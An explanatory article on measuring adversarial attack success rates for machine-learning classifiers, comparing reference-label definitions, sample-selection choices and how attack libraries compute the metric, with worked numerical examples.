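# Ground Truth and Sample Selection in Measuring Adversarial Attack Success

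## What an attack success rate is meant to measure

An attack success rate is a percentage that describes how well a deliberate attempt to fool a machine-learning model works. Researchers alter each sample in a test set, run the model on the altered samples and report the share they count as successes. The measure began in research on image classifiers and has spread to language models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that people now routinely use it to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack beats another, and argue that the rates often don't support such claims. Calculating the rate only requires dividing one count by another, but it is hard to decide what to include in each count.

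### Attacks on a classifier

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test set for such models, holds 10,000 small colour pictures, each with one of ten labels (cat, ship, truck and so on). A clean input is a test sample that no attack has altered. A model's clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs for which its label matches the test set's label.

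The attacker adds a perturbation, meaning a change to the input. Its size needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, and a model that answered "ship" would be right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reasoning that a small enough change leaves the true class alone, so it should not lead the classifier to a wrong answer. In the *cifar10 challenge*, a public contest to break one classifier, an attacker may move each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit that researchers write as ε (epsilon) = 8/255. A colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range, and a person would see much the same picture. But the attacker may shift every value in the image at once, and may choose each direction to do the most damage. An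 adversarial example is an input designed in this way to make a model err.

Attackers differ in their goals and in their knowledge of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack untargeted if it aims at any wrong label and targeted if the attacker picks the label in advance. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute which changes to the pixels would most increase its error. A transfer attacker doesn't need such access to the target model, and instead builds the adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and then tries them on the target. Transfer attacks make successes harder to count, because either model may have misclassified the clean input.

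Papers on defended models normally report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) points out. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly both before and under attack. For 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, Bunzel reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, an ordinary undefended network scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust.

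Under some definitions, but not all, the attack success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy, so an attack that leaves a model with 53% robust accuracy has a 47% success rate. The name alone doesn't show which definition is being used.

### Three decisions behind every rate

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the formula for attack success rate as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. To compute a rate from this formula, an evaluator must also choose a reference label, which samples to count, and a rule for success. The reference label is the answer with which to compare the attacked model's output. It might be the model's own earlier prediction, the true label of the clean input, or the true label of the perturbed input. The rule for success specifies whether the output must only differ from the reference label or must match the attacker's target,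 and how large the perturbation may be.

Papers differ in which samples they include and what they count as a success. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by every sample in the dataset and counts a misclassification as a success only if the perturbation stays within ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the images the model originally classified correctly for untargeted attacks, but by all images for targeted attacks. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that many papers require a correct prediction on the clean input, while some accept any change of prediction. A metric's name does not reliably indicate how it was calculated either. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for the same quantity.

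An invented example shows how much can turn on this. A classifier labels ten pictures before and after an attack.

| Image | Test-set label | Prediction before attack | Prediction after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | automobile | automobile | truck |
| 2 | ship | ship | truck |
| 3 | cat | cat | dog |
| 4 | deer | deer | horse |
| 5 | bird | bird | bird |
| 6 | frog | frog | frog |
| 7 | horse | horse | horse |
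| 8 | dog | cat | dog |
| 9 | automobile | truck | truck |
| 10 | airplane | ship | ship |

The model's clean accuracy is 70% (images 1 to 7) and its robust accuracy is 30% (images 5 to 7). The attack's success rate depends on how success is defined and which images are counted. If success means that the attacked prediction differs from the test-set label, the attack succeeds on images 1 to 4, 9 and 10, or 60% of all ten images. If it means that the attacked prediction differs from the model's original prediction, the attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 and 8, or 50%. If only the seven images that the model originally classified correctly are counted, the attack succeeds on four of them, or 57%. Dividing those four successes by all ten images gives 40%.

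If the attacker wanted the model to classify every image as a truck, the attack succeeds on three of the ten images, or 30%. One of those three is image 9, which the model already classified as a truck before the attack. If the study then adds a second model that misclassifies images 5 and 6, and keeps only the images that both models classify correctly, five images remain. The attack makes the first model misclassify four of them, so the rate rises to 80% even though the first model's predictions have not changed.

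### The property and the number

Researchers want to know how easily an attack makes a model err. They cannot observe that property directly, so they compute a percentage and treat it as a measurement. Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where testers wanted to score things, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Of the 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks that the paper reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

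BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in language models, illustrates a simple measurement failure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found that the ranking by accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model might therefore score higher on BBQ because it reasons better, even if its biases haven't changed.

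Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the phenomenon they care about and nothing else. Two of the rates from the ten pictures fail that standard. The 60% includes images 9 and 10, which the model got wrong in the same way before and after the attack. The 50% includes image 8, where the attack corrected a mistake. Such corrections can be common. When *MiniFool* (2025) applied an attack of that name to a network that reads handwritten digits, about 80% of the images that the network had first misclassified were classified correctly afterwards. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also take images and text, counts only the samples that the model answered correctly before the attack, so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence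 and Targeted Control*, restrict their success rate in the same way for much the same reason, and also report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

A success rate is valid or invalid only as evidence for a particular claim, so the rates other than 57% are not necessarily mistakes. Suppose the operator of a system wants to know how often it will give wrong answers while under attack. A wrong answer on image 9 may harm the operator as much as one on image 1, and in that case 60% is the figure to use.

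Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between measuring a quantity badly and choosing the wrong quantity to measure. They illustrate the second fault with a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A computer could score that test without error, but nobody would learn anything about safety from the result. A poor choice of reference label or of samples is usually the second kind of fault, so a larger test set will not fix it.

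The choice of reference label sometimes matters very little in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the three candidates nearly always coincide when a classifier is highly accurate and perturbations are small. If a model misclassifies one clean image in a hundred, including or excluding those images changes the attack success rate by at most one percentage point. But defended models are seldom that accurate. In Bunzel's data, 38 defended models for CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred labels, have an average clean accuracy of 66.61%, so on average they misclassify about a third of the images before any attack begins.

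### Comparing attacks and comparing models

People usually put one of two questions to an attack success rate: which attack is stronger, or which model is more robust.

To compare attacks, researchers hold the model fixed. The *cifar10 challenge* does this with its single classifier, whose accuracy falls to 55.55% under a one-step attack called FGSM and to 47.04% under a twenty-step attack called PGD. The classifier makes the same mistakes on clean images in both cases, so those mistakes should favour neither attack, provided that everyone counts in the same way.

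It is easy to compare success rates that were computed over different sets of images by mistake. The introductory guide to the RobustBench software runs two attacks on one model with 50 images, four of which the model misclassifies before any attack. For PGD, the guide calculates robust accuracy by subtracting the success rate over all 50 images from one. The result is 58%, which implies a success rate of 42%. For APGD, a variant of PGD, the log counts only the 46 images that the model classified correctly, and records 19 successes, or 41%. APGD is the stronger attack, since it lowers robust accuracy to 54% and has a success rate of 46% over all 50 images, but comparing 42% with 41% would suggest that PGD is slightly stronger.

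Researchers compare models by holding the attack fixed, but a low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close each came to the best result that any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with one software library's implementation and 26% with another's. The models also differ in clean accuracy, which can change their ranking even when the attack is strong.

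Models can rank differently by robust accuracy than by attack success rate on correctly classified images, as two neighbours on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 show. The model in 11th place classifies 92.23% of clean images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For the model in 12th place, the figures are 88.74% and 66.11%. The 11th model therefore has slightly higher robust accuracy, but AutoAttack causes it to misclassify 27.8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 25.5% for the 12th.

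The same list has a more extreme example in 92nd place, a small five-layer network with a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. AutoAttack breaks 27.0% of its correct answers, a smaller share than the 11th model loses. Hardly anyone would choose the small network for that reason, because it misclassifies more than half of the images even without an attack. The images that a weak network classifies correctly are presumably the easy ones, and those may well be harder to attack.

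Samples that suit one question can mislead on the other. For ranking untargeted attacks on a single model, it makes sense to count only the images the model classified correctly, since only those have correct answers for an attack to change. For ranking models, the same rule gives each model a different set of images. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under the old treatment against two-year survival under the new one. Both figures may be accurate, but the comparison is worthless. Researchers who want to rank models can use robust accuracy over the whole test set, which counts both a model's mistakes on clean images and those the attack causes. Or they can keep only the images that every model classifies correctly, which tests all the models on the same images but probably leaves out many of the hard ones.

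## What the attacked prediction is compared with

Each of the three possible reference labels gives a different definition of a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares these definitions and presents a simple learning problem on which they give very different results.

### Three definitions of success

Let h be the model and c the true labelling, so h(x) is the label the model gives to an input x and c(x) is the correct label. The attacker may replace a clean input x with any x' within distance r of it. Each definition of a successful attack yields a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn clean input x has at least one successful x' within distance r.

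| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk at distance r |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change success | h(x') ≠ h(x) | Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ h(x)] |
| Original-label success | h(x') ≠ c(x) | Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x)] |
| Error-region success | h(x') ≠ c(x') | Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x')] |

Diochnos and colleagues call original-label success "corrupted instance" because the model receives a corrupted version of x and must predict the label of the original. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and an attack achieves error-region success if it moves the input into that set.

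If r is zero, the attacker cannot change anything, so the prediction-change risk is zero for every model. The other two risks equal the model's ordinary error rate, because their definitions count mistakes the model makes without any attack as successes.

Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness for each kind of success as the average distance an attacker must move a clean input to succeed. A higher value means the model is harder to attack.

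These risks concern whether a suitable x' exists, no matter how hard it is to find. A real attack has to search for one and may miss it, so a success rate measured over all test inputs tends to understate the corresponding risk.

### Two assumptions that make the definitions agree

All three definitions give the same result for an input if the model classified it correctly before the attack, h(x) = c(x), and the perturbation does not change the true label, c(x') = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call these conditions initial correctness and truth proximity.

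If initial correctness holds, h(x) equals c(x), so prediction-change success and original-label success are the same. If truth proximity holds, c(x) equals c(x'), so original-label success and error-region success are the same. A researcher who wants to report errors on the perturbed inputs therefore needs both assumptions when measuring prediction changes, but only truth proximity when comparing predictions with the original labels.

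If a model's original prediction is wrong, changing it may be harmless or even welcome. Suppose a model classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, and after the attack classifies it as a cat. The attack counts as a success under the prediction-change definition, although the model is now right. If the model still classifies the picture as a dog after the attack, the attack counts as a failure under that definition, although the prediction is wrong.

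Without truth proximity, original-label success can also miscount. Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so heavily that it becomes an 8. Both prediction-change and original-label success then count a model as fooled if it correctly answers "8", and fail to count the mistake if it still answers "3".

The definitions differ most clearly for a perfect model, where h and c are the same function. No attacker can make it err, so its error-region risk is zero and its error-region robustness is infinite. It may still look fragile under the other two definitions, because its answer changes whenever the true answer does. Diochnos and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that correctness and robustness can conflict under original-label success.

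*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) states that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. Truth proximity, the assumption that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, is reasonable there when perturbations are small. But defended models often fall well short of initial correctness, the assumption that the model classifies the unperturbed input correctly.

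### How the definitions score existing mistakes

If truth proximity holds, as it usually should for small changes to a photograph, every input falls into one of five cases. The true label is "cat" throughout the table.

| Case | Before attack | After attack | Prediction-change success | Original-label success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | cat | cat | no | no |
| Right to wrong | cat | dog | yes | yes |
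| Wrong to same wrong | dog | dog | no | yes |
| Wrong to another wrong | dog | horse | yes | yes |
| Wrong to right | dog | cat | yes | no |

Error-region success would match the last column in every row, since the perturbed picture still shows a cat.

The two definitions disagree only on the third and fifth rows. In the ten-picture example, the attack corrected one mistake and left two uncorrected, so prediction-change success was 50% and original-label success was 60%. If it had corrected two mistakes and left two uncorrected, the rates would have been equal but would still have been based on different pictures. Equal rates therefore don't prove that two papers used the same definition.

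The last row matters most because prediction-change success counts a corrected mistake as a successful attack. Running *MiniFool* only on the digits its network had first misclassified, and counting changed predictions, would give a success rate of at least 80%, even though the attack had mostly corrected the network's errors.

The opposite error is to rate a bad model as robust because its predictions never change. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that a trivial network can pass a prediction-change test by always making the same incorrect prediction. For example, no attack can change the output of a network that labels every CIFAR-10 picture a ship, so attack success is 0% if success means changing the prediction. If success means that the prediction differs from the original label, the rate is 90% with or without an attack,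 because only a tenth of the test pictures are ships.

An attack that changes one wrong answer to another counts as a success under both definitions, even though the model was already wrong. Switching between the two reference labels doesn't exclude these cases. A researcher who wants to exclude them has to leave out the inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

### A task whose true labels are always known

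Comparing all three definitions requires c(x'), the true label of the perturbed input. As Wang and colleagues note, error-region success typically cannot be measured, because nobody has labels for the perturbed points. A test set has labels only for its clean inputs. The attacker chooses x' based on how the model responds, so the perturbed inputs differ for each model and each attack setting. People therefore cannot label them in advance and would have to label a new set after every run.

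The problem disappears if the true labelling is a formula, because a computer can then work out the correct label for any input, including one that the attacker has just altered. Diochnos and colleagues used formulas called monotone conjunctions. Each input is a string of n bits, and the true rule c accepts it only if the bits at certain positions are all 1. The learned rule h is also a monotone conjunction, but may check different positions. The attacker flips bits, and the distance between two inputs is the number of positions at which they differ.

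Write |h| and |c| for the number of boxes that each rule names. If every form is equally likely, Diochnos and colleagues proved the following about the average number of changes an attacker needs:

- For prediction-change success, it is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- For original-label success, it lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
- For error-region success, it lies between 1/16 of the smaller of |h| and |c| and one more than the smaller of them. If h = c, it is infinite.

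The first two results do not depend on the size of the true rule. A learned rule that names far too many boxes will look robust under both, even though an attacker can easily cause a real mistake.

Suppose a form has 100 boxes, the true rule requires 20 of them to be ticked, and the learned rule requires all 100. A random form has about half its boxes ticked, so both rules reject it. To change the model's prediction, the attacker must tick all the empty boxes, about 50. Original-label success requires the same 50 changes, because the correct answer for the original form was "reject" and the attacker needs the model to answer "pass". But only about ten of the 20 boxes in the true rule are empty. If the attacker ticks just those, the correct answer becomes "pass" while the model still rejects the form, so about ten changes are enough to produce a real error.

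The formulas in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* also give the share of forms on which an attacker can succeed with a fixed number of changes. The following table shows this share for the same two rules when the attacker is allowed 21 changes.

| Definition | Average changes needed | Share of forms open to attack with 21 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change success | about 50 | about 2 in a billion |
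| Original-label success | about 50 | about 1 in a million |
| Error-region success | about 10 | all of them |

Nearly all of the one in a million are forms that the model got wrong to begin with.

FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, ends up with such a rule. It starts with a rule that requires every box to be filled, and drops a box from the rule whenever that box is empty on a form that should pass. Diochnos and colleagues tested it with 100 boxes, 7,232 training forms and true rules of 30 different sizes. For each size they ran the training 500 times, each time with a new random rule, and estimated robustness on another 10,000 forms per run.

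If the true rule names 20 boxes or more, fewer than one random form in a million should pass. The training data then almost never include a passing form, so FIND-S keeps all 100 boxes. The learned rule is still nearly always right, because "reject" is nearly always the correct answer. Its average error is below 0.01% for true rules of 14 to 99 boxes. With clean accuracy this high, initial correctness holds almost perfectly, and the measured curves for prediction-change and original-label robustness were nearly identical, at about 50 changes. High clean accuracy does not ensure truth proximity, which fails here, and error-region robustness was only about half the number of boxes in the true rule.

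The results for small rules went wrong in the other direction. If the true rule named eight boxes or fewer, FIND-S learned it exactly, so the model never erred and its error-region robustness was infinite. But for a rule of eight boxes, the prediction-change formula gives 4 + 1/256. By that measure, and by original-label success, an attack needs only about four changes on average to succeed.

The size of the gap depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tried the Swapping Algorithm, which improves a short checklist by adding, removing or exchanging boxes. In their set-up, its checklists never had more than eight boxes. When the true rule had 20 or more, all three measures gave nearly the same values, because the learned rule was now shorter than the true one. Prediction-change robustness stayed slightly above the others, because even a form the model already gets wrong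 must be altered before its prediction changes.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to images. A single tick can change a form's correct label from fail to pass, but altering each pixel by 8/255 seldom changes an image's correct label. Diochnos and colleagues say that their theoretical bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Their checklists still show that the choice of definition can determine whether a model looks robust.

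### When each definition is the right one

Prediction-change success suits questions about stability, meaning whether the output depends on details that ought not to matter. It requires no labels, so the operator of a deployed system can test it on live inputs, and errors in a test set's labels cannot distort the result. The definition works best for one input at a time. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier measure of this kind, the probability that a random perturbation of a given input changes the prediction. For a measure of a whole network, they compared predictions with the true label of the original input instead, partly because a trivial network that is always wrong in the same way would otherwise count as stable.

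Original-label success suits cases where the user cares about the original input. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, to which imperfect equipment adds random noise. Even if the noise made a diseased organ look healthy, the correct diagnosis would still be the one for the clean image. The same applies when an attacker tampers with a camera's picture of a stop sign, since the sign itself has not changed. Original-label success is also practical because test sets already include the labels it needs.

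Of the three definitions, only error-region success guarantees that the model made a mistake on the input it received, because it compares the prediction with the true label of that input and ignores the original. A spammer might edit a message until the filter delivers it. If the edits removed everything that made the message spam, the filter was right to deliver it and the spammer has gained nothing, but both other definitions would record a successful attack.

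Because of this guarantee, Diochnos and colleagues recommend error-region success as the default in theoretical work, and it lets them prove results about every possible classifier. Suppose inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier errs on 1% of them. An attacker can raise the error to 50% by changing at most about 117 bits per input, whatever the classifier and the true labelling. This is possible because most inputs lie near one that the classifier already gets wrong, and the attacker only has to reach it.

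No such theorem could hold for the other definitions. A classifier that gives every input the same label, and is wrong on 1% of them, has a prediction-change risk of 0% and an original-label risk of 1% at any distance. In that case, the theorem describes an attacker who changes inputs until they belong to the rare class, which the classifier never recognises. Those are real errors, but they are very different from a model labelling an altered image "dog" when it still shows a cat.

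Some researchers want to rule out such cases without giving up the guarantee. Diochnos and colleagues mention a stricter definition that requires the attacked prediction to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). If the perturbation changes the true label, predicting either the new label or the original one does not count as a successful attack. This definition also needs the true label of the perturbed input, so it is no easier to measure.

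Most experimenters keep perturbations small, compare the attacked prediction with the original label, and treat the result as an estimate of error-region success. Diochnos and colleagues accept this as an approximation but object to using it as the definition, because doing so hides the assumption of truth proximity.

### What attack libraries compare with

Many researchers use a comparison built into a software library instead of writing their own. These comparisons differ between libraries, as a small example from Holistic AI's code shows. The example has four inputs and two classes, 0 and 1.

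| Input | True label | Prediction before attack | Prediction after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack broke one correct answer, on input 1, and repaired one mistake, on input 3.

MindArmour, a library from Huawei (2019), compares the attacked prediction with the user-supplied label for the original input and divides the number of successes by the total number of inputs. Its evaluation class never receives the model's predictions on clean inputs, so it cannot separate mistakes caused by the attack from mistakes the model already made. For untargeted attacks, SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* applies the same rule by computing one minus the accuracy on the attacked inputs. Both libraries rely on the user to supply true labels. A user who passed in the model's clean predictions instead would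 get prediction-change success without any warning.

AdvSecureNet also compares the attacked prediction with the true class, but counts only inputs that the model initially classified correctly, according to the library's *Evaluation* page. Holistic AI's *Metrics* page gives an equivalent formula for "adversarial accuracy", the share of initially correct predictions that remain correct after the attack.

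Holistic AI's source code has a second mode that the formula doesn't show. If the user passes "None" instead of the true labels, the function returns the share of all predictions that stayed the same. This switches the measure from original-label to prediction-change success and also enlarges the set of inputs. A companion function, "empirical robustness", averages the relative size of the successful perturbations, and always counts a perturbation as successful if it changed the prediction. The documentation describes the samples with changed predictions as ones that the attack caused the model to misclassify, which is wrong for input 3.

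Foolbox handles initial mistakes differently. Version 2.3 defines misclassification as a predicted class that differs from the original class. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, if the model already misclassifies an input, the library doesn't run the attack and returns the unaltered input as an adversarial example at distance 0. This only makes sense if the reference is the supplied label, since the model's prediction for an unaltered input can't differ from itself. The example code on the PyPI page *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks* counts failed attacks and initially misclassified inputs separately. Calculating the success rate from the failure count alone would include the model's initial errors as successful attacks.

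Applied to the four inputs, these rules give three different success rates:

| Library | Reference label | Inputs counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's MindArmour | supplied label | all four | input 1 | 25% |
| SecML-Torch | supplied label | all four | input 1 | 25% |
| AdvSecureNet | true label | 1, 2 and 4 | input 1 | 33% |
| Holistic AI, with labels | true label | 1, 2 and 4 | input 1 | 33% |
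| Holistic AI, without labels | prediction before attack | all four | inputs 1 and 3 | 50% |
| Foolbox 2.3, all adversarials returned | supplied label | all four | inputs 1 and 3 | 50% |

The last two rows match by coincidence. Holistic AI's function counts input 3 because the attack corrected the model's prediction, and Foolbox counts it because the model misclassified it before the attack.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation doesn't make fully clear whether its compute_success function measures original-label or prediction-change success. According to the *art.utils* page, the function takes the "correct labels" of the clean samples if the attack is untargeted, which suggests original-label success. But it also takes the clean samples themselves, which a plain comparison with the correct labels would not need. A user can check by running the function on one input that the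 model gives the same wrong label before and after the attack, since only original-label success counts that input.

The toolbox also needs a reference label earlier, when it builds the perturbation. The Fast Gradient Method, its version of the one-step FGSM attack, pushes an input away from the label the user provides or, if there is none, from the model's own prediction. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page, this default is meant to avoid "label leaking", in which a perturbation computed from the true label reveals that label to the model.

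This default controls how the toolbox makes the attack, not how it scores it, but it can still affect the score. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, an attack that pushes away from "dog" may well land on "cat" and correct the mistake, while one that pushes away from "cat" isn't aimed at changing the wrong answer. A study that builds its attack from predictions and scores it against true labels may therefore record failures on inputs where the attack worked as designed.

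A metric's name is little help in telling which samples it is computed over. AdvSecureNet uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all samples that the model classifies correctly under attack, whereas Holistic AI divides by the number classified correctly before the attack. The *Evaluation Metrics* page in the documentation of HEART, another library for testing models under attack, uses "robust" performance for all samples and "adversarial" performance for those classified correctly beforehand. In AdvSecureNet's own example, the model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 700 under it, so its adversarial accuracy is 70%. If the 700 all come from the 950, Holistic AI's function would return 73.7% under the same name.

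## Counting inputs the model already got wrong

If a classifier has 60% clean accuracy, how an evaluator counts the 40% of inputs it got wrong before the attack can change the measured attack success rate by tens of percentage points. Simple algebra shows the size of the change and when one published rate can be converted into another.

### The formulas

Let a be the model's clean accuracy and q the conditional success rate, the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. The initially wrong inputs make up the remaining 1 − a of the test set. Let w be the share of these still wrong after the attack, and c the share whose prediction changes. Assume for now that the test labels are right and that no perturbation changes the correct answer.

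The attack turns correct answers into wrong ones on a fraction aq of the test set. These inputs count towards both original-label and prediction-change success, and the two measures differ only in what they add for inputs the model already got wrong. The last column applies the formulas to the ten-picture example, where a = 0.7 and q = 4/7. Of the three pictures the model got wrong before the attack, two kept their wrong label and the attack corrected one, so w = 2/3 and c = 1/3.

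| Rate | Formula | Ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original-label success over all inputs | aq + (1 − a)w | 40% + 20% = 60% |
| Prediction-change success over all inputs | aq + (1 − a)c | 40% + 10% = 50% |
| Robust accuracy | a(1 − q) | 30% |

An attack can leave an initially wrong input with the same wrong label, move it to another wrong label or correct it. The first two outcomes count towards w and the last two towards c, so w + c equals 1 plus the share of initially wrong inputs that move to another wrong label. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives (1 − a)(w − c), which is the share of all inputs that kept a wrong label minus the share that the attack corrected.

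The table also shows why original-label success and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. After the attack the model is right on four of the ten pictures, but robust accuracy is only 30% because the attack corrected one of those four. In general, the sum falls short of 100% by the share of all inputs that the attack corrected, (1 − a)(1 − w), which is zero when w = 1.

A reader who knows the original-label rate S and the clean accuracy a can calculate q as (S − (1 − a)w)/a. If w is unknown, setting it to 1 gives a lower limit on q, and setting it to 0 gives an upper limit. With S = 50% and a = 80%, q lies between 37.5% and 62.5%.

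### When mistakes stay mistakes

In a worst-case evaluation, w is always 1. The attacker may submit any input within distance ε of the original, including the original itself. If the model already misclassifies the original, the attacker can leave it unchanged and still get a wrong answer. The same follows from Carlini and colleagues' definition of robustness, which takes the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each input and averages it over the inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the largest loss on every initially wrong input is 1.

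With w = 1, original-label success becomes 1 − a(1 − q), the complement of robust accuracy. It cannot fall below 1 − a, the model's clean error, so even an attack that does nothing gets that score.

A real attack can fall below that floor, because perturbing an input the model already gets wrong may push the model back to the right answer. A white-box attacker can avoid this by checking the model's answer first, as Foolbox does when it returns an already misclassified input unaltered. A transfer attacker who never sees the target's answers doesn't know which inputs the target gets wrong, and so perturbs all of them.

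*NatADiff* (2025), a study of attacks that use image-generating diffusion models, reports results that suggest an attack can correct some of a model's mistakes. In its table of success rates, ViT-H, a large vision transformer, misclassifies 10.9% of clean images but 10.5% of images with perturbations that PGD computed on a different network, ResNet-50. If both rows cover the same images, w is at most 96%, so the attack must have corrected a few mistakes. The effect is small here but could be larger elsewhere.

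DeiT, another vision transformer, misclassifies 7.4% of images in the row for clean images. The same PGD attack has a success rate of 8.2% on DeiT, which would look like weak but real transfer without that baseline. If every image DeiT already got wrong stays wrong under attack (w = 1), the attack made fewer than one in a hundred of its correct answers wrong.

An evaluator can also impose w = 1 on a transfer attack by counting an input as lost if the model gets it wrong either before or after the attack. This gives robust accuracy as defined here. It is slightly lower than the accuracy an operator would observe under a blind transfer attack, because the attack accidentally corrects some of the model's errors.

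### Two models that change places

Suppose Model P has 95% clean accuracy and a 50% conditional success rate, while Model Q has 60% clean accuracy and a 30% conditional success rate. An evaluator tests both on 1,000 inputs, with w = 1.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 50 | 400 |
| Right before, wrong under attack | 475 | 180 |
| Right before and under attack | 475 | 420 |
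| Conditional success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Original-label success over all inputs | 52.5% | 58% |
| Robust accuracy | 47.5% | 42% |

Q looks more robust by the conditional rate, and P by the other two. All three rates are correct, but they don't all measure the same thing. The conditional rate measures how likely the attack is to make the model wrong on an input it would otherwise get right, which is useful for studying whether a training method makes correct predictions more stable. Robust accuracy measures how often the model would be right if every input were attacked, which is more useful for choosing between the two models for use under attack. Original-label success over all inputs is robust accuracy expressed as an error rate.

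A fourth number, aq, is the share of all inputs on which the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one. It measures the accuracy lost to the attack, which is 47.5% for P and 18% for Q. It overstates Q's robustness even more than the conditional rate does, because Q had less accuracy to lose, and a model that was wrong on every input before the attack would get 0%, the best possible score.

P leads in robust accuracy as long as its advantage in clean accuracy outweighs its disadvantage under attack. P starts with 1.58 times as many correct answers as Q, but Q keeps 1.4 times as large a share of its correct answers under attack. If Q's clean accuracy rose to about 68% and its conditional rate stayed the same, the two models would tie. Above that, Q would do better on every measure in the table.

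Prediction-change success cannot establish which model is more robust. With w = 1, c is the share of initially wrong inputs that move from one wrong label to another, and can be anything from 0 to 1. P's rate therefore lies between 47.5% and 52.5%, and Q's between 18% and 58%. Which model appears more robust may depend on how often the attack changes Q's prediction from one wrong label to another, which few users would care about.

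Readers can calculate both success rates when a paper reports both clean and robust accuracy. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports both accuracies for more than twenty fast methods of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. On CIFAR-100, the SSAT method reaches 66.79% clean accuracy and 18.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. The conditional success rate is therefore 1 − 18.83/66.79, or 71.8%, while original-label success over all inputs is 81.2%. About 33 of those 81 points are mistakes that the model made without any attack. For a second method, GAT, the accuracies are 65.52% and 22.06%, so the success rates are 66.3% and 77.9%. GAT resists the attack better by both measures, because the two models have nearly the same clean accuracy.

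### A transfer benchmark without clean accuracies

The conversion fails when a paper omits clean accuracy. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. They used 1,000 labeled images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In most tests they built the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, changing each pixel by up to 16/255, then tried them on twelve other targets, five of them defended.

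They define the attacker's goal as an altered image that the model gets wrong when it got the clean image right, but their formula for the success rate drops the condition on the clean image. It divides the number of altered images whose predicted label differs from the true one by the number of all altered images. The result is aq + (1 − a)w, where a is the model's accuracy on clean images, q is the share of correctly classified images that it gets wrong after alteration, and w is the share of misclassified images that it still gets wrong after alteration. They don't report a for any target.

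One of the defended targets, AT, is an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier from *Fast is better than free* (2020). I-FGSM, a weak transfer attack that repeats FGSM in ten small steps, scores 39.7% on it. OPS, the untargeted attack with the highest average over all the targets, scores 60.9%.

The first of these figures is odd because I-FGSM scores only 7.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, and 17.7% on Inception-v3, and neither model has a defence. A weak attack is unlikely to work several times better on AT, which was trained to resist attacks. More likely, AT misclassifies a large share of the images even without an attack, and the formula counts those mistakes as successful attacks.

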